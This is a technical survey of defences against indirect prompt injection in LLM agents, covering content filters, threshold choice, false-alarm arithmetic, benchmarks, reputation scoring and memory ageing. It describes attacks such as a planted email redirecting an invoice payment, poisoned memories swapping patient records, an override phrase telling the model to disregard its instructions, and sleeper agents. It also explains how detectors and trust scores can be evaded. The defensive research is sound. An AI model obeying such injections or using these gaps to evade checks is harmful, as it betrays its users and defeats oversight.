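# Trust gates, anomaly filters and quarantine as defences against prompt injection in LLM agents

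## How injected instructions reach an agent and where filters stand

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions on a person's behalf, such as reading email, searching the web, editing code or moving money. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent will read while doing a task for its user, and the agent carries them out. One family of defences uses filters that score each piece of incoming content or its source, keep badly scoring content away from the model, and limit what the agent learns from sources that have earned little trust.

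*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches outside text, an attacker with no access to the conversation can plant prompts where the application is likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications, and catalogued the possible harms, from data theft to self-spreading worms.

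### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps, two of them optional. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents, and it may reason in writing. Then it writes a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, called an observation. The loop then starts again with the observation added to the model's context, the text the model works from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition of an agent that people check on it far less often than it acts.

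In a hypothetical example, a user asks an office assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant opens the invoice, looks up the supplier's account record, checks recent transactions and reads an email thread, making 20 observations in all. Nineteen are harmless, but one email contains an outsider's instruction to send money to a different account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, includes a similar case that pairs a user's request to pay a December bill with an attacker's goal of moving money to the attacker's account.

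### Why a model can take data for an order

Ordinary software has ways to keep commands and data apart. Attackers slipped commands into database input fields in the 1990s, and engineers developed countermeasures. Modern processors can also mark a region of memory as non-executable. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that LLMs have no equivalent. In their example, which involves no attacker, they told Phi-3-medium to act as an email client, ignore any requests inside the emails, and summarise the inbox. One email asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model issued the call to send it.

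Zverev and colleagues also measured how well models separate instructions from data. They placed a short probe question once among the instructions and once inside the data, and checked the output for a word that would show the model had answered it. In one case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. Among cases where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, the separation score is the share where it is absent when the probe is data. A perfect model scores 1. None of the models they tested achieved high separation, and prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024, so the exact scores matter less now than the method.

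Developers use special markers to show the model which text comes from the user, which from a tool, and which from its own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to recover the marker from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifiers on text whose style and marker disagreed. In three models, the classifiers gave text that sounded like a user but sat inside a tool's markers a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but in a separate experiment they reworded injected text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument,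 and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

This is the main reason to put a filter outside the model. The software that runs the loop fetched the planted email through a mail tool, so it can identify the source with certainty instead of inferring it from how the text sounds. But it can't determine whether an instruction in that email is an attack or ordinary business.

### The four stages of a filter

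The general pipeline has four stages. The first three act after a tool returns an observation and before its text enters the model's context.

1. **Score.** A detector rates the text itself, for instance with an anomaly score (how unlike normal content it is), or a lookup rates the source with a trust score. The trust score draws on provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what went into it.
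2. **Compare.** A gate sets the score against a threshold. It blocks the observation if the anomaly score is too high or the trust score too low.
3. **Dispose.** Quarantine keeps the blocked content away from the model that can act. The system may delete it, strip out the suspicious part, hand it to a second model without tools, or hold it for a person. AgentDojo's detector does something blunter and aborts the whole run.
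4. **Learn.** After the episode, the system decides what the agent may store in long-term memory, and how much weight the outcome should carry if it serves as a training signal.

Suppose the detector in the invoice example scores the planted email 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate blocks everything above 0.80, so it stops the email. But the supplier's own reminder, which asks for payment by Friday and quotes an account number, might well score 0.84 and be blocked too. Filtering is difficult in large part because business email is full of legitimate instructions.

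The learning stage matters because an injection can persist in an agent's memory. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document retrieved in a routine search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. In the invoice example, the assistant might pay the right supplier today but save the attacker's account number as the supplier's new details. Every check on today's payment would find nothing wrong. Chu also found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers tested attacks that build up across sessions, so the usual scores do not cover this stage.

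A gate can also be placed later in the loop. *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates a guard model that inspects the proposed action just before the tool runs. In the example, it would examine the payment to the unfamiliar account and not the email that prompted it. Such a gate can catch an injection whose text looked innocent, though by then the model has read the text and may have based several steps on it. Other defences change the prompt, retrain the model, or restrict which tools it can use. Syed and colleagues warn against comparing results directly across defences that intervene at different layers.

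### Five measures on the invoice example

Two of the usual measures, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, describe only the filter. For example, 100 runs of the invoice errand with the planted email present would produce 1,900 harmless observations and 100 malicious ones. If the filter flags 95 of the harmless observations, its false-alarm rate is 95/1,900, or 5 percent. If it also passes 10 of the malicious ones, its miss rate is 10 percent.

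The other three measures describe the whole agent. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the assistant makes the attacker's payment. Benign utility is the share of errands it completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes with the planted email present. For this last measure, Debenedetti and colleagues count a run as a success only if the attack caused no side effects.

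Getting from the filter's measures to the agent's takes some assumptions. Let the errand depend on just two of the 20 observations, the invoice and the account record. With both in hand the assistant pays correctly 80 percent of the time. It acts on 40 percent of the injected instructions that reach it. The filter deletes whatever it flags, and all errors are independent. Then:

- Attack success rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percent, well below the miss rate, because the model ignores some of what gets through.
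- Benign utility is 0.80 × 0.95² ≈ 72 percent, since both of the needed documents must survive the filter.
- Utility under attack is 0.72 × 0.96 ≈ 69 percent.

| Measure | No filter | This filter | Filter that blocks everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Benign utility | 80% | 72% | 0% |
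| Utility under attack | 48% | 69% | 0% |

The last column shows why an attack success rate should not be quoted on its own. A filter that blocks every observation reduces both the attack success rate and the miss rate to zero, but the assistant never sees an invoice. A weak agent's low attack success rate can also overstate its security. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, under 1 percent of attacks succeeded against Command-R+, but the model completed only 25 percent of ordinary tasks. GPT-4o completed 69 percent, and 48 percent of attacks against it succeeded. They attribute this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task too, even when the injection has worked.

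The middle column depends on details that the error rates don't show. If the planted instruction is in the invoice itself instead of a stray email, the same filter still keeps the attack success rate at 4 percent. But the errand now succeeds only when the filter misses the attack, the account record survives, the model ignores the instruction and the payment goes right. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 5 percent, compared with 48 percent without any filter. If the instruction stays in the stray email but the filter aborts the run at any alarm, a clean run of 20 observations gets through with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent, and benign utility drops to about 29 percent.

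### How AgentDojo and AgentDyn score a run

Most published figures on these defences come from simulated offices and shops. AgentDojo simulates a workspace with email and calendar, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

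Scoring needs no human or LLM judge because each task comes with a small piece of code that inspects the simulated world after the run, for example to check whether money moved and to whom. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models through all four settings, describes attack success as determined by that final state and the record of tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

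Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn* to address what they see as gaps in AgentDojo. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it goes. They also found that existing benchmarks rarely contain helpful instructions in outside content, so a filter can treat every such instruction as hostile and block almost nothing the agent needs. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks across shopping, GitHub and daily life, paired into 560 cases. Every user task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow, such as a notice to fetch a one-time password from the inbox. The average task takes 7.1 steps, against 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDojo places some injections in the main text of a harmless person's website, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic, so AgentDyn confines injections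 on web pages to advertising space that a stranger could buy.

AgentDyn reports the same three agent-level measures, and one real filter tested on it behaved much like the hypothetical filter that blocks everything. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks without attacks, and 38 percent of attacks succeeded. With ProtectAI's detector, a small classifier that screens tool outputs, under 1 percent of attacks succeeded, but GPT-4o completed none of the attack-free tasks. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before any outside content arrives, scored zero on all three measures with every model, although on AgentDojo it had combined near-zero attack success with high utility. Li and colleagues attribute the zeros to the fixed program, which can't cope with open-ended tasks. Set-up may also play a part, since *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn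 runs on the ground that it needs extensive policies for each setting.

Small differences in AgentDyn scores deserve little weight. With 60 user tasks, a single task moves benign utility by 1.7 points, and undefended GPT-4o scored slightly higher under attack than without one. The default attack also uses a well-known template, which Li and colleagues suspect was in the training data of many newer models. Without any defence, these attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against GPT-5-mini, 0.9 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0 percent against GPT-5.1. Attacks tailored to the scenario raised those rates only to 2.1, 3.0 and 5.6 percent. A filter in front of such a model can prevent very few successful attacks in this test, so its AgentDyn scores mostly measure how much it interferes with legitimate tasks.

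## Setting the threshold of a content gate

In the invoice example, a threshold of 0.88 instead of 0.80 would have let the supplier's genuine reminder (0.84) through and still stopped the planted email (0.91). But the operator has to set the threshold before the emails arrive, and the next attack might score 0.86 and get through. The operator therefore has to base the threshold on how harmless and malicious content score across many messages, and on how rare attacks are.

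### From text to score

Most content gates get their score from a small classifier or from a general-purpose LLM acting as a judge. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a classifier. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, a tiny number for a language model, and its only job is to label text as harmless or malicious. A gate built on it works like this:

1. The agent's software takes a new observation and cuts it to a length the classifier can read.
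2. The classifier computes one number for "harmless" and one for "malicious", and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the pair into two probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "malicious" is the score, *s*.
3. The gate compares *s* with a threshold, τ. If *s* ≥ τ, it blocks the observation. Otherwise the text enters the model's context.

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) and a threshold of 0.5. They chose 0.5, the score at which the classifier rates its two labels equally likely, because the midpoint is a common choice and earlier evaluations had used it.

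A threshold of 0.5 is a natural default, but it ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. If *p* is the true probability that an observation is malicious, blocking it is worthwhile when *p* × (harm from a missed attack) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (harm from a false alarm). If the two harms are equal, this is true when *p* is above 0.5. If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is true when *p* is above 0.01.

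An LLM judge is slower and more flexible. The developer writes a prompt describing what an attack looks like, and the judge reads the observation and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model generates that confidence as text, so a judge that outputs 0.9 isn't necessarily right 90 percent of the time.

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines pattern-matching scripts with an LLM judge in software that sits between an agent and its tools. The scripts are quick and run first. Each returns a label (benign, suspicious or malicious) and a confidence, and it fires only if the label is "malicious" and the confidence reaches that script's own threshold. If any script fires, CAITLYN blocks the text without calling an LLM. Otherwise it makes two LLM calls with different guidance and treats the text as malicious if either call flags it. A script that crashes or times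 out counts as having found nothing, so a broken script doesn't halt ordinary work, but an attack that only that script would have caught gets past the scripts.

### Choosing a threshold under a cap

As the threshold rises, the false-alarm rate falls or stays the same, and the miss rate rises or stays the same. The gate blocks everything at a threshold of 0 and almost nothing near 1.

Suppose the invoice assistant's developer collects 2,000 harmless observations and 100 malicious ones, scores them all, and counts the errors at four thresholds. These numbers are invented:

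| Threshold | Harmless items flagged | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 160 of 2,000 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 60 of 2,000 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 4 of 2,000 | 0.2% | 28% |

A common way to choose the threshold is to cap the false-alarm rate and take the lowest threshold that stays within the cap. A higher threshold would miss more attacks when the cap is already met. With a cap of 1 percent, the developer picks 0.80 and lets 10 percent of attacks through. With a cap of 0.2 percent, the threshold is 0.95 and the miss rate nearly triples. The developer needs only the harmless scores to set the threshold, as with percentile thresholds for anomaly scores, and uses the malicious examples to measure how many attacks the gate misses at that setting.

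Tian and colleagues instead capped misses. One of their filters scores text by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model predicts it. They looked for the most permissive threshold that let none of their attacks through. At that setting, the filter blocked 71.8 percent of harmless content.

The nearest published example of a cap on false alarms comes from a gate on actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks each command or tool call just before it runs. Hand-written rules give a first verdict, and an LLM judge can make it stricter only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. On 630 test actions, the rules alone raised false alarms on 2.1 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.1 percent of dangerous ones. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge reduced misses to 0.9 percent and left false alarms at 2.1 percent. This was the best result among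 several judges, though all four stronger judges improved on the rules. An earlier version without the confidence threshold consulted the judge on every action the rules had not blocked and took the more severe verdict, and false alarms rose from 2.3 to 9.0 percent.

### Why most flags can be false

When attacks are rare, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are false alarms. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 observations and 10 of them are malicious. A gate that catches 90 percent of attacks flags 9 of the 10. If it also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless observations, that adds about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of the 109 flags are real attacks, or roughly 1 in 12.

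In general, let π be the share of observations that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

share of flags that are real = π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

For half the flags to be real in this example, *f* would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or 1 false flag per 1,100 harmless observations. The problem is easy to miss in testing because test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. On 1,000 items, half of them malicious, the same gate would flag 450 attacks and 5 harmless items, so 99 percent of its flags would be real.

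The same correction applies to a single score. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmless and malicious texts, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.99 then means that text with that score is 99 times as common among attacks as among harmless content. If only 1 observation in 1,000 is an attack, the odds that the text is malicious are 99 to 999, or about a 9 percent chance. So the score can't be used directly as *p* in the cost rule above, even when the classifier is well calibrated on its own test data.

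How much false alarms matter depends on what the gate does with the observations it flags. If a person reviews each one, they will see about 11 false alarms for every real attack and may well start approving flagged observations by habit. If the gate silently deletes them, nobody is interrupted, but the assistant loses 100 harmless observations to keep out 9 attacks. That may still be worthwhile when the attacks move money.

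### The chance of a false alarm in a whole task

Users experience false alarms task by task. If the gate flags a harmless observation with probability *f*, it passes one with probability 1 − *f*. If errors on different observations are independent, it passes all *n* observations in a task with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that it flags at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For the invoice assistant's 20 observations, this gives 18 percent at *f* = 1 percent and 64 percent at *f* = 5 percent. The table also includes a task of 7 observations, about the average number of steps in AgentDyn, and a long task of 100 observations.

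| False-alarm rate per observation | 7 observations | 20 observations | 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 7% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 30% | 64% | 99% |

The formula also gives the highest *f* at which no more than a share *a* of harmless tasks suffer a false alarm. That limit is 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*n*), which is close to *a*/*n* when *a* is small. If up to 5 percent of 20-observation tasks may be disturbed, *f* can be at most about 0.26 percent. In the invented table, only the threshold of 0.95 meets this limit, and it misses 28 percent of attacks. An agent that takes on longer tasks needs a lower limit on *f*, so the same gate will let more attacks through.

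The independence assumption is rarely true. A supplier who writes "please pay by Friday" in one email probably writes it in the next, so false alarms tend to come in groups. If a task's observations are always either all flagged or all passed, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is *f*. Whatever the dependence, that chance is at most *n* × *f*, which is 20 percent for 20 observations at *f* = 1 percent. The 18 percent calculated under independence is therefore close to the worst case at low error rates.

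When false alarms are concentrated in one kind of task, fewer tasks are affected overall, but users who run that kind of task see more of them. Suppose the gate wrongly flags 10 percent of observations in billing tasks and none in other tasks, and one task in ten is a billing task. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1 percent. Only about 9 percent of all tasks have a false alarm, half the share there would be if false alarms were independent. But 88 percent of billing tasks have one, so the accounts department would probably switch the gate off.

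### What detectors catch at their usual settings

Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on text alone, with no agent involved, using each detector's default threshold. They used attacks from four benchmarks and one shared pool of harmless text. The small classifier in their test is ProtectAI's, and the figures under each benchmark are the shares of attacks caught:

| Detector | AgentDojo | ASPI | SafeClawBench | AgentDefense | False-alarm rate |
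| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword patterns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Small classifier | 96.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 45.2% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 100% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 0% |
| LLM judge shown examples | 100% | 69.9% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 0% |
| CAITLYN | 100% | 76.3% | 63.7% | 76.4% | 2.8% |

The plain judge caught every attack on AgentDojo but only 50 and 63 percent on the two sets where it did worst. Showing it four worked examples made it worse on every set except AgentDojo. Part of the drop from its AgentDojo result comes from testing a different kind of attack. SafeClawBench puts the malicious text in the user's own prompt, and ASPI puts it in the user's reply to a question from the agent, so neither directly tests a gate on tool results. Still, a developer who had tested the judge only on AgentDojo would have expected it to miss almost no attacks.

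A lower threshold might not have helped much, even though the judge raised no false alarms and so had room to be stricter. When the judge labels an attack benign, there is no "malicious" confidence to compare with a threshold. Liang and colleagues scored such texts 0 when they drew their threshold curves. Catching these attacks requires a different prompt or a better judge. Results can also vary between runs of the same set-up. CAITLYN caught 63.7 percent of the SafeClawBench attacks in this run and 82.1 percent in a separate one.

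Prompt Guard 2 also seems to respond mostly to how an attack is worded. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) used it as a filter for Nemotron, an open-weight model, on the InjecAgent benchmark. One version of the benchmark adds a stock phrase to each attack, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. On that version, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 33.7 to 0.2 percent. Without the phrase, the rate fell only from 26.7 to 24.7 percent. On AgentDojo with Gemma, another open-weight model, it fell from 39.5 to 16.1 percent.

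Keyword filters show a similar gap. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern-matching part of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. It caught about 92 percent of attacks that openly tell the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of subtler attacks without override keywords. Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, and so had little reason to understate its performance.

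Some attacks contain almost nothing for a detector to recognise. Liang and colleagues wrote a test set called *Emerging*, made up of 200 attacks that look like ordinary business content. In one example, a file lists a company's real security contact, then gives the attacker's address in a later status field. CAITLYN's existing detectors caught 16 percent of a held-out half of the set. CAITLYN can also write new detection rules from attacks it has missed, and adding four of these rules raised the figure to 30 percent without adding false alarms.

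### Prompt Guard 2 at 0.5 on poisoned memories

The test by Tian and colleagues puts the gate at a different point, between an agent's long-term memory and its model. An attacker plants one record in the memory. Later, a user asks about the same topic, the memory system retrieves relevant records, and a filter checks each one before it reaches the model. The three detectors that give a score between 0 and 1 all ran at a threshold of 0.5.

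| Filter | Poisoned record reaches the model | Attack succeeds | Harmless records blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 36.2% | 27.3% | 0.65% |
| ProtectAI | 39.1% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.2% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Perplexity, threshold 40 | 0% | 0% | 71.8% |

Prompt Guard 2 did best of the three filters but removed only about a quarter of the poisoned retrievals. Once a poisoned record got through, the attack worked about 76 percent of the time, with or without a filter, because these filters don't alter the records they let through.

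Some of the test conditions made detection harder. Tian and colleagues optimised the planted text using full access to the target model, and their judge had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how a strong judge would perform. But the harmless records were short synthetic conversations on subjects such as health and finance, with far fewer instructions than a business inbox would contain. This makes the zero false-alarm rates less impressive and means that a threshold of 0.5 was probably too high for this traffic. Both classifiers could have used a lower threshold, down to the point where they began to reject harmless records, but the published comparison keeps them at 0.5, so how much more they would have caught is unknown.

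### Why a threshold does not transfer

Yang acknowledges that AgentTrust's thresholds were set by hand, depend on which company's model serves as the judge, and would have to be tuned again if the model were switched. In the AgentTrust tests, Claude models worked with a loose threshold, but a GPT-family judge flagged ambiguous actions too readily and needed a tighter one. A confidence of 0.8 therefore means different things from different models, and a provider's model update could change a gate's false-alarm rate even if the threshold stayed the same.

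Even with the same model, the false alarm rate can vary widely with the traffic. Before any confidence threshold was applied, GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on 3.0 percent of harmless actions in Yang's first test set, 19.7 percent in the second and 6.9 percent in the third. DeepSeek's rates on the same sets were 5.3, 1.6 and 31.0 percent, so the set that was worst for GPT-5.5 was the best for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 2 percent on all three. The exact rates are uncertain because the sets are curated and the third has only 189 actions, but an increase from 3 to nearly 20 percent would make a tolerable gate unusable.

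The false-alarm rate of ProtectAI's classifier varied widely between tests. It raised no false alarms on the shared harmless pool in the CAITLYN study. When Liang and colleagues put it inside five real agents and ran harmless AgentDojo tasks, the rate was 0 percent in four agents and 57.7 percent in the fifth, a coding agent called opencode. Only opencode received the content through a native tool connection, which may explain the difference. The same classifier kept GPT-4o from completing any task in AgentDyn.

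Small test sets can miss false alarms. Munirathinam added a detector to prompt-shield and saw no new false alarms on 56 harmless samples. The same detector produced ten new false alarms on a set of 339 harmless texts chosen because they use vocabulary common in attacks. The second set was harder by design, but chance could also explain the difference. If the true rate of new false alarms were 2.9 percent on both sets, a test of 56 samples would produce none about 19 percent of the time.

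As a rule of thumb, if a gate raises no false alarms on *N* independent harmless samples, we can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/*N*. For 56 samples, that limit is about 5 percent, so the gate could still raise a false alarm in nearly two out of three 20-observation tasks. To support the 0.26 percent cap calculated earlier, a developer would need almost 1,200 harmless samples without a false alarm, drawn from the traffic the agent will actually see. CAITLYN holds some of its newly written rules in a trial mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it. This is a sensible way to collect such samples, but the 50 clean scans it requires can rule out only false-alarm rates above about 6 percent.

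Some mistakes remain at every threshold. In one of Yang's examples, an engineer reads a stored password to debug a failing service, and an attacker runs the same command to steal it. A detector that checks only the command must give both the same score, so the gate either blocks both or passes both. A supplier's genuine notice of new bank details and a forged one can also be identical. Telling such cases apart requires information from outside the text, such as who sent it and how that sender has behaved before. Prompt-shield already makes some use of a source's history. In one test, after ten texts from the same source had scored below its threshold, it blocked a later text from that source that it would otherwise have let through.

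## Scoring the trust of sources, memories and other agents

A trust score gives a gate information that is not in the text itself. The score can be based on where the content came from or on how its source has behaved so far. Systems score stored memories and other agents as well as outside senders.

### Origin and track record

Trust fixed by origin depends on the channel through which content arrived. The invoice assistant's developer can assign trust levels in advance to the user, the accounts database, the assistant's own notes and outside email, and nothing a sender writes changes them. But the levels are coarse, because an email from a supplier of ten years gets the same level as one from a stranger.

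A trust score based on behaviour starts at a default value and changes as evidence comes in. It can help distinguish a known supplier from a stranger, but senders control their own behaviour, so a patient attacker can deliberately raise their score.

Either kind of trust can decide whether content enters the model's context, whether it goes into long-term memory, and whether an agent may use a capability such as making payments:

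| What the score unlocks | Rule based on origin | Rule based on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to the context | Admit outside email, marked as outside content | Hold back senders whose earlier messages raised flags |
| A write to memory | Store a claim from an email only with its origin attached | Stop an agent from writing once its score falls below a limit |
| A capability | Refuse to pay an account number known only from an email | Allow small payments after a long clean record |

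The assistant has to read outside email to do its job, so content should need little trust to enter the context but much more to trigger a payment. A system with one threshold for all three decisions will either block email the assistant needs or let weakly trusted content trigger payments.

### The trust that models already give

Models trust some locations more than others, even when nobody has assigned those locations trust scores. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical injected instructions in different parts of an agent's environment and counted how often the agent followed them, excluding runs in which it never read them. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's documentation (README and TODO files) about 2.6 times as often as instructions in code and data files.

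That ratio comes almost entirely from two of the seven attack goals, those labelled reconnaissance and SQL injection. Across all seven goals, the simple average of the published success rates is about 22 percent in documentation and 8 percent in code and data files. For those two goals, the averages are 71 and 22 percent. For the other five, they are about 2 and 3 percent.

Models also differ in which sources they trust most. In simulated office, travel and banking tasks, GPT-4o obeyed about 60 percent of the instructions it read in web pages and reviews, but only 28 percent of those in email. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to instructions in cloud documents and calendar entries. Strangers can write reviews and the README of a downloaded project, so a model's trust in a source is a poor guide to who controls the text.

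### Reputation as a Beta distribution

A standard way to score a track record is with the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability using two parameters, α and β. Here α is the accumulated good evidence, β is the accumulated bad evidence, and the trust score is the mean, α/(α + β).

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, use this to catch sleeper agents, which behave well inside a team of LLM agents until some trigger sets them off. A small auditing model screens each instruction that one agent sends to another. If the auditor has doubts, a jury of other agents votes, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence. The verdict then updates the sender's score:

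- after a safe instruction, α increases by ω
- after an unsafe instruction, β increases by ω × Ψ
- trust is *T* = α/(α + β)

The factor ω is larger for more critical tasks, and Ψ is a penalty well above 1. When *T* falls below 0.3, the system disconnects the agent and replaces it with a fresh copy with the same role but none of its memory.

Suppose an agent has α = 20 and β = 1, with ω = 1 and Ψ = 10 (invented values). Its trust is 0.95. One unsafe instruction reduces it to 20/31, or 0.65, and the agent needs 200 further safe instructions to get back to 0.95. From the starting values, five unsafe instructions in a row reduce trust to 0.28 and trigger the replacement. But if the agent had first built up α to 200, it could send 46 unsafe instructions and remain connected.

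*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) limits this advantage with a version of the rule that multiplies both α and β by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, before each update. If γ = 0.95 and each safe instruction adds 1 to α, α can never exceed 20. With a penalty of 10, five unsafe instructions in a row are therefore enough, however long the clean record is.

A heavy penalty also hurts honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. Nipu and colleagues show that if an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, its trust under their rule settles at ρ/(ρ + ω(1 − ρ)), where ω is now the penalty. An agent that passes 90 percent of its checks settles at 0.75 with a penalty of 3, but at 0.47 with a penalty of 10.

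Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four frameworks and five models. On average, it stopped 92.4 percent of attacks, excluding those the underlying models refused by themselves. The teams completed 84.9 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 85.4 percent without a defence. A stricter version, which isolated an agent after a single failed check instead of tolerating occasional failures, stopped only slightly more attacks (94.8 percent), but task completion fell to 66.5 percent.

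It did make isolation slow. In a case study of 100 turns, 20 of them attacks, the system removed the sleeper agent only at turn 69. The auditor and jury could still block individual instructions before then, so the earlier attacks did not necessarily all succeed. Because removal came so late, much of the protection came from the verdicts on single messages, which depend on most of the jurors being honest.

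### Stepwise updates and the 27 flags

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), by Bhardwaj, describes a shared memory store for several agents, with a simpler rule. Every agent starts with a trust of 1.0, and each event moves the score by a step:

*t*_new = *t* + δ/(1 + 0.01*n*)

Here *n* is the number of events already recorded for that agent and δ is the size of the signal. Flagged content counts as −0.03, a burst of unusual activity as −0.025 and a contradictory write as −0.02. Good signals count as between +0.01 and +0.02. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write to or delete from the memory.

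For a new agent, the first flag lowers trust by 0.03, the second by 0.03/1.01, the third by 0.03/1.02, and so on. After 26 consecutive flags, trust is 0.304, and the 27th brings it down to 0.280. The store therefore accepts writes from a new agent until it has raised 27 flags in a row. With contradictory writes instead of flags, the number is 42.

The same division by 1 + 0.01*n* makes an established agent harder to remove. If its score is still 1.0 (assuming that good signals can't push it higher), the number of consecutive flags needed grows with its history:

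| Events already recorded | Flags in a row before the block |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 27 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 289 |

An attacker can also mix good behaviour with bad. Two low-error-rate signals, at +0.02 each, more than offset one flag, so an agent could be flagged on every third event without its trust score ever approaching 0.3.

Bhardwaj's published tests use a Beta distribution instead of this rule, starting at α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a trust of 0.67. An agent that poisoned the memory from the start ended at 0.048, while honest agents ended around 0.945. A sleeper agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then injected false content for 100, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If each bad write added the same amount to β, the score would have fallen below 0.3 after about 77 of those 100 writes. For whoever reads the memory, the number of bad writes that get through before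 an agent's score drops matters more than the final gap between good and bad agents.

A behaviour score also rates the agent that writes the record. If the honest invoice assistant copies an attacker's account number from an email into memory, the record gets the assistant's high score.

### Memories that lose trust with age

Scoring each record separately avoids part of this problem. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. In the attack, an ordinary user leads the agent to store a false note that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent can then answer questions about the first patient with the second patient's data.

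One defence gives each new record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model rates the agent's output for safety and relevance, and further checks look for known poisoning phrases and dangerous code. Records with a high enough score go into memory. At retrieval, the system lowers each score according to the record's age and ignores records whose scores have fallen below a threshold.

Sunil and colleagues describe the ageing in words. One common formula for such a rule is exponential decay:

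effective trust = initial trust × 2^(−age/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of 90 days and a threshold of 0.5, a record that starts at 1.0 stays usable for 90 days and one that starts at 0.6 for about 24. This limits how long a poisoned record can do harm. It also favours new records over old ones, and the poisoned record is often the newest. A supplier's correct account number, stored a year ago at 1.0, would now score 0.06, while the false number that arrived yesterday would have lost almost nothing. Nor can age show whether a contradiction is an attack or a real change, since suppliers do change banks and hospitals do move records.

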